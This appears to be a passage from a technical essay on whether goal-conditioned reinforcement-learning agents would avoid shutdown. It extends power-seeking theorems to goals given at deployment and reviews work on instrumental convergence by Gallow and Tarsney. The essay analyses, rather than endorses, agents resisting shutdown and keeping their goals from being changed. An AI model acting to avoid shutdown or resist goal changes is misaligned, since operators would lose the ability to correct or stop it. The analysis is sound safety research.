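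For trained goals, both requirements can fail. In the earlier corridor example, for instance, the agent could have left its room and reached the states whose rewards the proof swaps. Suppose that it learned to stay in the room under one word and that the operator now uses a new word. With the same rewards and discount factor as before, we can count the objectives that favour each choice in the corridor:

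| Best choice in the corridor | Trained word | New word |
|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 1 | 6 |
| Shutdown | 2 | 4 |
| Tie | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 12 |

Under the new word, all 12 arrangements of the rewards are possible, and the storeroom wins more often, as the theorem predicts. The corridor is the same in both cases, but the evidence from the agent's decision to stay in the room does not apply to the new word.

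Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, run into the same difficulty with trained behaviour when they try to compute feasible sets from recorded data. They prove that the observed actions need to be optimal only in the states the expert visits. But checking this also requires knowing where the untried actions would have led, which recordings often do not show. This problem does not arise for a held-out goal, because there is no behaviour to check.

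The lack of constraints also applies to safe behaviour. Suppose the trainer includes a shutdown button in every episode and trains the agent to press it on request, whichever trained word is the goal. Every compatible objective for those words must make pressing the button optimal in the situations that occurred in training. But if M_T is a product, the objectives for a new word remain unrestricted.

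All this depends on the goal staying fixed during an episode. If an operator can replace "red" with "green" halfway through, and the agent plans for that possibility, then rewards under "green" can affect which actions are best under "red". The training record for "red" then restricts the objectives for "green" as well.

### A minimum for each goal

The original theorem now gives a result about mappings. For any goal g and any new situation in which the theorem's conditions hold under g, with n usable recurrent states, shutting down is the single best choice under g for at most 1/(n + 1) of the mappings in M_T. Leaving ties aside, avoiding shutdown is optimal under g for at least n/(n + 1) of the mappings.

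The proof looks at one goal at a time:

1. Fix the objectives for all the other goals and let only m(g) vary.
2. Because M_T is a product, m(g) can be any member of the same set, whatever the other objectives are. For a held-out goal this set is Θ, and for a trained goal it is G_T(g).
3. The single-goal theorem applies to this set, so shutting down is the single best choice for at most 1/(n + 1) of its members.
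4. Every way of fixing the other objectives gives a group of mappings with the same size and the same upper limit. These groups together make up M_T, so the limit holds for M_T as a whole.

Step 4 counts mappings, so there must be finitely many of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests rounding rewards for single objectives, and this is enough here too. Swapping two rewards only rearranges values already on the rounded scale, so the resulting vector is always in the set.

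In the corridor example, M_T contains 5 × 12 = 60 mappings. Shutdown is the single best choice under the new word in 4 × 5 = 20 of them. The theorem's upper bound is 30 because there is only one usable recurrent state.

To turn these shares into probabilities, we need the random-draw assumption for mappings, which says that training is equally likely to produce any member of M_T. The agent then avoids shutdown with a probability of at least n/(n + 1) on each goal for which the conditions hold. Suppose there are K such goals. The expected share of them on which the agent avoids shutdown is the average of the separate probabilities:

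E[share] = (1/K) · Σ P(the agent avoids shutdown on g) ≥ n/(n + 1), summed over the K goals.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the quantities are related. The minimum for the expected share therefore still holds when the goals are connected, as long as the probability for each goal is unchanged. It also holds if operators type some requests more often than others, because a weighted average of numbers that are all at least n/(n + 1) is at least n/(n + 1).

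The number of usable recurrent states may differ between goals, for instance because the agent faces each request in a different place. If half of the goals have one such state and the other half have nine, the minimum probabilities are 50% and 90%, and the expected share is at least 70%. If the conditions hold for only half of the goals, and each of those has nine usable states, the theorem guarantees an expected share of at least 45%, because it doesn't cover the other half.

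### Why a minimum for each goal is not a minimum for all of them

Even if most agents avoid shutdown on any given request, there may be no majority that avoids it on all requests, because different agents can make up the majority on each one, as a case with two requests shows.

In a new situation, an agent can shut down or enter a loop where it can stay forever. For each request, its objective assigns 5 to one of these options and 0 to the other. This gives four mappings. In the table, "off" means that the agent shuts down and "on" means that it enters the loop, with the result for request 1 given first:

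| Original mapping | Swap under request 1 only | Swap under both requests |
|---|---|---|
| off, off | on, off | on, on |
| off, on | on, on | on, off |
| on, off | off, off | off, on |
| on, on | off, on | off, off |

For each request, half of the mappings lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is the minimum for n = 1. Only a quarter of the mappings lead it to avoid shutdown on both requests.

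The swapping argument cannot prove that a majority avoids shutdown on both requests, because a swap that prevents shutdown under one request may cause it under the other. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem would need at least one fixed permutation that turns each of the first three rows into "on, on". Swapping the rewards under both requests does this for "off, off". But in the row "off, on", the same swap makes the agent stay on under request 1 and shut down under request 2.

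We could instead choose a different swap for each mapping and change only the requests on which it shuts down. But all three mappings would then become "on, on", which violates the theorem's condition that different permutations produce different vectors. Without this condition, the proof would count the same mapping three times.

A weaker guarantee is still possible. If the agent shuts down with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1) on each of K goals, the probability that it shuts down on at least one of them is at most K/(n + 1). It therefore avoids shutdown on all K goals with a probability of at least

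1 − K/(n + 1).

For 20 goals and nine usable recurrent states, this bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. It takes 39 usable states to guarantee that at least half of the agents avoid shutdown on all 20 goals, and 199 to guarantee that at least 90% do.

### Twenty goals at 90%

How many agents avoid shutdown on every goal depends on how their objectives for different goals are related. Suppose an agent stands in a hall with a shutdown button and nine doors, each leading to a room where it can stay forever. Every objective assigns 1 to one of these ten final states and 0 to everything else, so the agent shuts down only if its objective assigns 1 to shutdown. The operator tests 20 requests that never occurred in training, one at a time, and returns the agent to the hall after each test.

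If nothing links the requests, each one has ten possible objectives, and there are 10²⁰ possible combinations. A uniform draw from all of these combinations is the same as an independent draw for each request. The agent avoids shutdown on any given request with a probability of 9/10, and on all 20 with a probability of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122, or 12.2%.

The share of agents that avoid shutdown on every request shrinks as the number of requests grows. It is 53% with six requests, 48% with seven, and about one in 38,000 with 100.

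Now suppose that the goal doesn't affect the values of states the agent has never visited. The agent has never visited any of the ten final states, so a single objective determines its choice in the hall under every request. The 1 can be in only ten places, and in nine of them the agent avoids shutdown. So 90% of agents avoid shutdown on all 20 requests, and the other 10% shut down on all 20.

In this linked case, the swapping argument applies to all the requests at once, because a swap changes the shared values and so has the same effect on the agent's choice under every request. For any number of requests, at least n/(n + 1) of the linked mappings avoid shutdown on all of them.

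Other links give different results. If every trained agent treats exactly two of the 20 requests as an instruction to shut down, and every pair is equally likely, each request still leads to shutdown in 10% of agents, but no agent avoids shutdown on all 20.

| | No link | Same values under every goal | Two requests always lead to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests on which the agent avoids shutdown | 18 | 18 | 18 |
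| Agents that avoid shutdown on all 20 | 12.2% | 90% | 0% |
| On 18 or 19 | 55.5% | 0% | 100% |
| On 1 to 17 | 32.3% | 0% | 0% |
| On none | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10% | 0% |

An experiment could distinguish these cases by reporting results for individual agents, but not by reporting only the average rate of shutdown avoidance. If the values under different goals are not linked, an agent that shuts down on one request still has a 90% probability of avoiding shutdown on the next. If the values are the same under every goal, an agent that shuts down on one request will shut down on all the others, so a single test in the hall is enough to predict its behavior on all 20 requests.

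The difference matters to an operator who needs the agent to accept shutdown whatever it is doing. One agent in ten meets this standard if the values are the same under every goal, but almost none do if nothing links the goals. The probability of avoiding shutdown on at least one request is never lower than the probability for any particular request, so it is at least 90% in this example however the goals are related.

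The random-draw assumption favours the case where the objectives for different goals aren't linked. When M_T is a finite product, giving every mapping the same probability makes them independent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that infinite sets of reward functions often allow a suitable notion of probability too. But for infinite sets of mappings, someone has to choose that notion, and the choice can make the objectives independent or linked.

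## What does the argument predict for goals given at deployment?

An operator can take a goal-conditioned agent beyond its training by changing the agent's situation, the goal it is given, or both. The three cases are a trained goal in new states, a held-out goal in familiar states, and a held-out goal in new states. A state is familiar if the agent visited it in training under at least one goal. In each case, the random-draw assumption leads to predictions about whether the agent does as asked and whether it avoids shutdown. These predictions appear to be unpublished, but they follow from the minimum for each goal and the definitions behind it.

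### When every goal can have its own objective

In the earlier example of a hall with a shutdown button and nine doors, every objective assigns 1 to one of the ten final states and 0 to everything else. The operator types "green", meaning the room with the green door.

If "green" is a held-out goal, all ten objectives are compatible with training, however well the agent knows the hall. The agent has a 10% chance of going to the green room, a 10% chance of shutting down, and an 80% chance of entering a wrong room. It therefore avoids shutdown 90% of the time, but in eight out of nine of those cases it enters a wrong room. The probabilities are the same in a hall that the agent has never seen.

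Now suppose "green" was a trained word, but training took place in another building with no route to the hall. The agent's objective for "green" must make its trained behaviour optimal, which restricts the rewards in the training building. The ten final states in the hall remain unrestricted, so the probabilities there are again 10% and 90%. If one door led back to the training building, the agent would still behave as trained once there, but whether it chose that door would depend on how the rewards in that building compare with the unrestricted ones in the hall.

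The prediction is most extreme when the agent is in familiar states but is given a goal that was held out of training. As with the coloured tiles, the agent does what it is asked only by chance, even if it responded perfectly to every word it was trained on.

"Shut down" can itself be a held-out request. Doing as asked then means accepting shutdown, and in the hall the agent complies with 10% probability. In general, the probability is at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of usable recurrent states.

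### Goals that share structure

Agents would be useless for new requests if this were the whole story. A more realistic model lets goals share structure. Let φ(g) be a short list of numbers describing features of the goal input, and let W be a table with one row for each state and one column for each goal feature. The mapping is

m(g) = Wφ(g).

A state's reward under goal g is the sum of the numbers in its row of the table W, each multiplied by the matching goal feature in φ(g). Training can change W but not φ. A table W is compatible if it makes the training behaviour optimal under every trained goal.

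*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a closely related form, in which the reward for a step is a list of features of that step multiplied by a list of weights for the task. In the notation used here, a row of W describes the state and φ(g) supplies the weights. The paper also bounds how much an agent can lose by reusing old policies on a new task. Part of that bound grows with the distance between the new task's weights and the nearest weights for which the agent already has a policy.

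If a held-out goal's features are a weighted sum of the features of trained goals, its objective is the same weighted sum of their objectives. But if every word has its own feature, W has a separate column for every word, and the mapping is unrestricted again. Whether training determines the objective for a new request therefore depends on which features the agent uses.

The effect of this choice is visible in a task from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* The agent steers a point across a plane. Its training goals lie mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and its test goals lie on full circles of radius 10 and 20. Suppose that the reward of position (x, y) under goal (u, v) is

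2xu + 2yv − x² − y²,

which is highest at the goal and falls with the squared distance from it. This has the form Wφ(g), with φ(g) = (u, v, 1). If training fixes the objectives for any three goals on the arc, it fixes all of W, and the objective for every other point in the plane follows.

If we add a fourth goal feature, u² + v², it equals 100 everywhere on the training circle, so we cannot tell from training whether part of a state's reward comes from this feature or from the constant 1. We can still infer the objectives for goals on the lower half of the same circle, where the feature is also 100, but not for goals at radius 20, where it is 400.

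### Apples and bolts

Suppose a robot has learned to respond to "collect apples" and "collect bolts", which have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The operator now asks for both, and this new request has features (1, 1). The first column of W is the reward vector for apples and the second is the reward vector for bolts. The objective for the new request is the sum of the two.

The robot can take one of three crates, which ends the episode. It has taken all three in training, because sometimes one or two crates were missing. Let its objectives count the items requested:

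| Crate | "Apples" | "Bolts" | "Apples and bolts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 apples | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 bolts | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 apples and 4 bolts | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In training, the robot never took the mixed crate when all three crates were present. It does so now because the two known objectives add up to a new one. If training has fixed both reward vectors and their relative scale, every compatible W gives this result, so the robot follows the request even though it was never trained on it.

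*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated something similar. Its agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid containing two types of object, "coffee" and "food". It learned one policy for seeking coffee and another for seeking food. When given a positive weight for coffee and a negative one for food, it immediately produced a reasonable policy for collecting coffee while avoiding food, although it had never learned to avoid anything.

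In that experiment, people supplied the weights for each new task. A robot that receives only the words "apples and bolts" has to rely on its training for how much weight to give each.

### Why behaviour leaves the relative scale open

Multiplying every reward in an objective by the same positive number multiplies the value of every option by that number, so the best option stays the best. We could therefore multiply the robot's objective for "bolts" by any positive number c without changing anything it does in training. Under the combined request, the three crates are then worth

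- 5 for the apples
- 5c for the bolts
- 4 + 4c for the mixed crate.

Robots with the same training record can choose different crates, depending on c. The mixed crate is best if c is between 1/4 and 4. At c = 8, the robot takes the crate of bolts, which is worth 40, while the mixed crate is worth 36. At c = 0.1, it takes the crate of apples, which is worth 5, while the mixed crate is worth 4.4.

If the two objectives have independent scales drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, there is a 75% chance that the ratio of the scales is between 1/4 and 4. The robot then takes the mixed crate 75% of the time, compared with a third if it picks a crate at random. So shared structure makes the robot more likely to do as asked even when the scales are unknown, but no longer guarantees that it will.

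More observations of the same two requests do not solve the problem. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that even an agent's complete preferences between gambles over possible futures do not determine the scale of its reward function. Optimal behaviour reveals less, because it shows only which options are best.

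Mistakes can reveal the scale. In a standard model of noisy choice, an agent picks the better of two options more reliably when the difference in value is larger:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference)).

Here β measures how consistently the robot picks the better option. Suppose β = 1 and the robot chooses between the mixed crate and the crate holding only the requested item. Under "apples", the crates differ in value by 1, and the robot picks the better one 73% of the time. If its objective for "bolts" has twice the scale, the crates differ by 2, and it picks the better one 88% of the time. But it would also do so 88% of the time if the scales were equal and β were 2 under "bolts". The inference therefore works only if the observer knows β for both requests.

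A trainer may have given 1 point for each apple and 1 for each bolt, but the objectives the robot pursues need not keep those units. A more direct remedy is to include some mixed requests in training. If the robot takes the mixed crate when asked for both, c must be between 1/4 and 4, and further choices between other crates can narrow this range. The result then also applies to other held-out combinations, such as a request that counts each apple twice.

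### Shutdown under a combined request

Suppose the operator sends the robot to a new depot and asks for apples and bolts. The depot has a shutdown button and n rooms where the robot can stay forever, and no route connects it to the training states. Training has fixed the rows of W for those states, but it does not restrict the rows for the depot.

Krakovna and Kramar's swap still applies. We exchange the row for shutdown with the row for one of the rooms, which swaps the rewards of these two states under every request. The training behaviour remains optimal because it does not depend on either row. If shutdown was the single best choice under "apples and bolts", it no longer is after the swap. So shutdown is the single best choice for at most 1/(n + 1) of the compatible tables, as before.

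The actual share can be much smaller. Suppose γ = 0.9, there is one room, and each number in the rows for shutdown and the room is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The robot avoids shutdown 95% of the time under "apples" alone and 99.4% under "apples and bolts", where it chooses shutdown only if the room scores very low on both columns together.

This argument works only if the rewards under the new request are non-negative, which is guaranteed when neither W nor φ(g) contains negative numbers. A request such as "apples but no bolts", with features (1, −1), can make rewards negative, and the minimum may then no longer hold.

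Shared structure also makes the conditions about routes harder to meet. In the unrestricted version, a held-out word makes even a familiar room count as new. But if goals share W, behaviour under "apples" can restrict the rewards under "apples and bolts". For example, if the robot could have walked to the depot in training but never did, the depot's rooms cannot be worth much under the trained requests, so they cannot be worth much under their sum either. Skalse and colleagues describe this kind of exception for inferred rewards, which are almost unrestricted in unvisited states but must not make it worthwhile to leave the visited ones.

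The guaranteed minimum does not hold in familiar states. Training has fixed the rewards of the familiar alternatives to shutdown, which rules out the swaps used in the proof. Suppose the robot can stay at an apple store, worth 10 under "apples" and 0 under "bolts", or at a bolt store, worth 0 under "apples" and 10 under "bolts". It has never pressed the nearby shutdown button, which would be worth 6 under either word. Under either trained word, the robot prefers the matching store. Under the combined request, each store is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 12, so the robot shuts down.

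The following table assumes that the theorem's conditions hold wherever it gives a minimum.

| Case | Does as asked, unrestricted | Avoids shutdown, unrestricted | Does as asked, shared W | Avoids shutdown, shared W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained goal, new states | Only by chance | At least n/(n + 1) | Only by chance | At least n/(n + 1) |
| Held-out goal, familiar states | Only by chance | At least n/(n + 1) | Yes, if training fixed the component objectives and their scale | No general minimum |
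| Held-out goal, new states | Only by chance | At least n/(n + 1) | Only by chance | At least n/(n + 1) |

Shared W thus restores ordinary generalisation to new requests in familiar states, while the shutdown prediction still holds in new states. However, the model is still unrealistic about how well agents follow requests in new states. A crate of apples in the new depot has its own row in W, so a robot that has always collected apples elsewhere need not value it at all.

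### Training the agent to accept shutdown

Experience of shutdown can cancel the prediction. Suppose that the training yard has a stop light, and that the robot has learned to shut down when the light is red, whether the request is "apples" or "bolts". Take any training state with a red light and any other plan the robot could follow from there. Because shutting down was optimal under both requests,

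- under "apples", shutdown is worth at least as much as the plan
- under "bolts", shutdown is worth at least as much as the plan.

*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) explains that, in this reward model, the value of following a fixed plan is a weighted sum with the goal's features as weights. Adding the two inequalities therefore shows that shutdown is worth at least as much as the plan under "apples and bolts". The same holds for every other plan, so shutdown is optimal in that state under every compatible W, and the robot will shut down unless another plan ties with it.

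This result holds even if training does not determine the two objectives or their relative scale, because any combination with non-negative weights preserves the inequalities. A request with a negative weight, such as "apples but no bolts", does not preserve them. The result also does not extend to the new depot, where the robot has never faced the choice.

### When values carry over to new states

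For training to affect the robot's choice in the depot, its objective must treat new states like familiar ones. It can do this by describing each state in terms of the state's own features, such as the number of apples in the robot's crate and whether the robot has switched off under a red light. If states with the same features always have the same rewards, an apple is worth as much in the depot as in the training yard, and the robot can do as asked in the depot. The value of shutdown can carry over too.

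*Revisiting the shutdown problem* illustrates this with a person who finds an unattended albino snake. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal this one either, even though the situation is new. Similarly, an agent that recognises a shutdown request in a new situation may apply what it has learned about earlier requests.

Features weaken the shutdown prediction even if training does not constrain the value of shutdown. If nine rooms in a hall all look the same to the agent, they must have the same reward, so the proof can swap the value of shutdown only with the value they share. That leaves one swap instead of nine, and the guaranteed minimum falls from 90% to 50%.

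Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward of this kind in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player's final reward is the sum of fixed values for the items collected. If an agent stays in the first room to get a key, swapping the values of the key and a sword can make it leave to get the sword. This single swap guarantees only that leaving is favoured at least as often as staying. When every screen can have its own reward, the guaranteed ratio of leaving to staying is far larger.

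If training does fix the value of shutdown, the prediction from counting no longer applies, but the agent may not comply. An agent that has learned to treat being switched off as worthless will avoid it in every new situation that offers something it values. Even training that rewards compliance may give only a lower bound on how much the agent values shutdown. Suppose the robot always shut down under a red light, but the apples it gave up were never worth more than 4. Its behaviour shows that it values shutdown under a red light at 4 or more. A robot that values shutdown at 5 and one that values it at 12 would have the same training record, but only the second would comply in a depot where continuing is worth 10.

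An agent's behaviour also depends on which features it learned to value. Brown and Young's agents tended to pursue new objects that shared features with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent that learned to accept shutdown from a round red button might therefore accept it from other round buttons but not from a square red one.

Some evidence indicates that training on choices related to shutdown has effects beyond the training situations. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) penalised agents for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, which encourages them to choose at random between shorter and longer ones. They then gave language models a different kind of choice, in which the models could give something up to influence when they were shut down. The paper reports that the training lowered the average probability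 of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

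## Would randomly chosen objectives really favour power in goal-reaching tasks?

Even if training draws an agent's objective at random from those compatible with its training, the agent will probably avoid shutdown only if most of these objectives favour staying on. Krakovna and Kramar's proof that most do relies on two conditions that goal-reaching tasks often violate. The proof assumes that no reward is negative, but trainers often penalise a goal-conditioned agent at every step until it succeeds. It also requires a state that the agent can keep revisiting, but many tasks end as soon as the agent reaches its goal.

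### Rewards below zero

*Hindsight Experience Replay* uses such penalties. In its bit-flipping environment, the agent receives −1 at every step until its row of bits matches the target. A simulated robot arm that pushes a box receives 0 at each step when the box is close enough to the requested position, and −1 otherwise.

To see how much the sign matters, take the earlier example in which an agent can either shut down or move in one step to any of n states where it can stay forever. Shutdown still pays its reward once, and γ is 0.9, but each reward is now uniform between −1 and 0. Let shutdown cost u. A loop that costs v per step costs v/(1 − γ) in total, so it beats shutdown only if v is less than (1 − γ)u. The agent shuts down if no loop is this cheap:

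P(shutdown) = ∫₀¹ (1 − (1 − γ)u)ⁿ du = (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ) / (n + 1)

The table shows how often the agent avoids shutdown. It also includes rewards drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

| Loops | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 87.4% | 14% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 35% |

With negative rewards, the agent is more likely than not to stay on only if there are at least 16 loops. Patience also has the opposite effect from before. With nine loops, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the chance of avoiding shutdown from 35% to 4%, because a patient agent gives more weight to later penalties.

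The swapping argument now works in reverse. Suppose staying in some loop is best. Its reward must be closer to zero than the reward for shutdown, since the agent would incur the loop's penalty repeatedly. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown becomes the best choice. At most n objectives, one for each loop, can turn into the same shutdown objective this way. Ignoring ties, staying on is therefore best at most n times as often as shutdown, so n/(n + 1) is now the maximum probability that staying on is best, instead of the minimum.

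The middle column shows that a few negative rewards do not reverse the prediction. If positive and negative rewards are equally likely, an agent with several loops to choose from will probably find one with a positive reward, which it can collect forever. The prediction reverses when nearly everything the agent can do while switched on gives a negative reward.

### Why the zero point matters

Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices. It does here because the rewards stop at shutdown, which in effect gives the agent 0 at every later step. If the agent instead kept collecting the shutdown state's reward after being switched off, as in the model Turner and colleagues use, it would avoid shutdown with probability n/(n + 1) in all three columns.

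Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a stark version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study an idealised agent that knows how its environment works and maximises its expected total reward. They prove that death, after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions, has exactly the same value as permanently entering a state with a reward of 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it when another action has positive value, but if all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

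Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a safety mechanism, by building an agent that destroys itself once it becomes capable enough to do so, though they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own dangers. They also note that an agent that must learn how its environment works can never learn from its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that it is safe. But if it never tries a fatal action, such as jumping off a cliff, it may go on believing that the action is fatal. Similarly, an agent that has never pressed its shutdown button may go on believing that pressing it would be fatal.

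Training may not determine the zero point of the reward. If every training episode lasts for a fixed number of steps, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so the training behaviour remains optimal. But the agent's response to a new shutdown button can change. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, shutdown gives a reward of 0.5 once, and a neighbouring loop gives 0.2 per step. The loop's discounted return is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent stays on. After we subtract 1 from both rewards, the loop's return is −8 and shutdown's is −0.5, so the agent shuts down.

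The random-draw assumption therefore requires a range of rewards to draw from, as well as a set of compatible objectives. The prediction about shutdown results partly from restricting those rewards to non-negative values.

### Tasks that end on success

Suppose that an agent has to reach a target d steps away, and that the episode ends when it arrives. One trainer gives it 1 for arriving and 0 at every other step. Another gives it −1 for each step that leaves it short of the target and 0 for arriving. If the next step counts in full, the two returns are

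A = γᵈ⁻¹

B = −(1 + γ + … + γᵈ⁻²) = (A − 1)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, B is 10A − 10, so the two reward schemes rank all routes to the target in the same order, even if the arrival time depends on chance. As long as success is the only way to end an episode early, we cannot tell from training behaviour which scheme better describes what the agent pursues.

The two schemes differ once the agent can also end the episode by shutting down. Under the first scheme, shutting down gives a return of 0, which is worse than any chance of reaching the target. Under the second, it brings a penalty of 1 and prevents all further penalties, while walking to a target five steps away brings a total penalty of 3.44. The agent therefore shuts down whenever the target is at least three steps away. If the penalties continued after shutdown, shutting down would bring a total penalty of 10, so the agent would head for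 the target.

The swap in the original proof also fails when tasks end on success. The agent visits its goal state only once, so a goal d steps away has a discounted visit count of γᵈ⁻¹, which never exceeds 1. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5 and an outcome three steps away gives 6. At γ = 0.9, the distant outcome is worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, so the agent shuts down. If the rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 6 and the distant outcome is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so the agent still shuts down.

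A weaker argument, based on counting the outcomes the agent can reach, still holds. It uses Turner and Tadepalli's definition of retargetability, which does not require repeated visits. If shutdown and n other outcomes are all one step away, and their rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent therefore avoids shutdown with probability n/(n + 1), whether the rewards are positive or negative.

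Distance weakens this result. Suppose that the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, that the n outcomes are each d steps away, and that the agent receives nothing on the way. Shutdown, still one step away, wins outright if it pays more than γᵈ⁻¹, and otherwise wins if every distant reward is too low to make up for the delay. The chance of avoiding shutdown works out as

P(avoids shutdown) = γᵈ⁻¹ · n/(n + 1).

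No number of outcomes can raise this above γᵈ⁻¹. At γ = 0.9 and a distance of ten steps, the limit is 39%.

The next table compares this case with objectives that have a single target. There are nine outcomes besides shutdown, and γ is 0.9. In the single-target rows, the target is equally likely to be any of the ten outcomes, including shutdown.

| Objective | 1 step away | 5 steps away | 10 steps away |
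|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the target, 0 elsewhere | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Independent rewards between 0 and 1 | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| −1 per step until the target, penalties stop at shutdown | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| −1 per step until the target, penalties continue after shutdown | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first row is the natural model of a simple request to reach something. The prediction holds there however far away the target is, because even a heavily discounted target is worth more than nothing. But in the two bottom rows the agent gets the same request, and the only difference is how the objective treats the time after shutdown.

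Avoiding shutdown before reaching a target is also a very limited form of power-seeking. Acquiring tools or resources would usually require a detour. At γ = 0.9, a five-step detour multiplies the value of the target by 0.59, so an agent with a 50% chance of success would take the detour only if it raised that chance above about 85%. An agent whose chance was already 60% or more would never take it, because even certain success would not make up for the delay.

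### Random desires and Bostrom's list

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and better technology. This claim, known as *instrumental convergence*, is more general than the theorem about shutdown. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's claim on a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random.

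Gallow assigns a random score to each possible complete history of the world, including what Sia does in it, rather than rewarding individual states. Every history has the same average score, scores are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and the score of one history is independent of the score of another. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected score.

So for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. We can see why by reflecting all the scores about their average, so that a history 3 points above it moves to 3 points below. The reflected scores are just as probable as the originals, and they reverse Sia's preference between the two acts. In the earlier example with one loop and rewards between −1 and 1, for instance, the agent avoids shutdown exactly half the time.

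With more than two acts, the probabilities need not be equal, but in a one-off decision with k acts, each has at least a 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ chance of being best. This bound also applies to the loop example, where each choice leads to its own history and every history has an average score of zero. Shutdown and the three loops make four choices, so the agent must shut down at least 12.5% of the time, and the actual figure is 12.6%.

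Gallow does find some systematic tendencies. If the scores also follow a normal distribution, Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. The expected score of an act that could lead to many different histories is an average of many scores, so it is usually close to the overall average. An act with only one possible result has a more variable score, so it is more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst. For example, if one of three acts has only one possible result and the other two each spread their chances over a huge number of histories, the first is best about half the time and each of the others about a quarter of the time.

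This tendency does not clearly favour survival. Gallow points out that if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. Cognitive enhancement may also leave more to chance, because Sia cannot be sure what she would choose afterwards.

Sia also tends to keep her present desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and later choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Her choice is between the better of two histories and a single fixed one. When the scores of these three histories are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time. The equivalent for a goal-conditioned agent would be stopping the operator from replacing "red" with "blue" halfway through a task.

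Finally, Sia tends to keep later choices open. Suppose she sees one prize a day for ten days and can take only one. She takes the first prize only if she prefers it to all nine others, so she waits 90% of the time. This matches the result for a hall with a shutdown button and nine doors, so Gallow's model supports the prediction about shutdown on this point.

But an agent that prefers to keep its choices open may still risk its life. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if Sia commits to a whole plan at the start, she will probably play.

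Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at most weak support to the claim that superintelligence will probably cause a catastrophe. An act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be improbable. It is also unclear whether wiping out humanity would leave less to chance or keep more choices open, since people might respond unpredictably and a world without other agents might give Sia fewer decisions to make.

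### Comparing plans or first moves

The best reply to Gallow came from a reader of Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* The result that any two acts are equally likely to be preferred compares one complete plan with another, but the reader argued that instrumental convergence depends on how many of the *best* plans begin by gaining power. In the game with ten prizes, Sia is equally likely to prefer either prize in any pair, yet nine times out of ten her best plan begins with waiting.

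The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which the agent can edit over a million steps. The agent can make small edits throughout, or spend the first step on technology that makes every later edit ten times larger. Gallow answered that two tendencies might conflict. Sia might favour technology because more plans include it, but it might also avoid technology because the results are less predictable. The reader removed both factors by making the world fully predictable and giving the agent the same number of actions with and without the technology. The reader expected that the best plan would still begin with technology for most random desires.

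Whether randomly chosen desires favour power depends on how they vary between similar histories. Suppose four plans without technology lead to nearly identical histories, while four plans with it lead to very different ones. If Sia values the nearly identical histories equally, she is in effect choosing among five options, and a plan with technology is best 80% of the time. If each history has its own independent score, she is choosing among eight, and a plan with technology is best half the time.

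The reader's argument therefore works if similar histories have similar scores, which Gallow's independence condition rules out. Other readers thought this condition was unrealistic for the same reason. But dropping it can also weaken the case for power-seeking, as in the earlier hall example, where nine identical rooms allowed only one swap.

### When can options be ranked by power?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about random goals. A goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each final outcome. The random draw must treat all outcomes alike, give every region of possible utility functions some probability, and almost never produce an agent indifferent to everything. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

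Tarsney measures power by the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. Several comparisons follow:

- If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it.
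- If the larger set contains the smaller one only after we relabel the outcomes, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the smaller one. It is strictly more likely to do so if the larger set also extends beyond the relabelled set in every direction.

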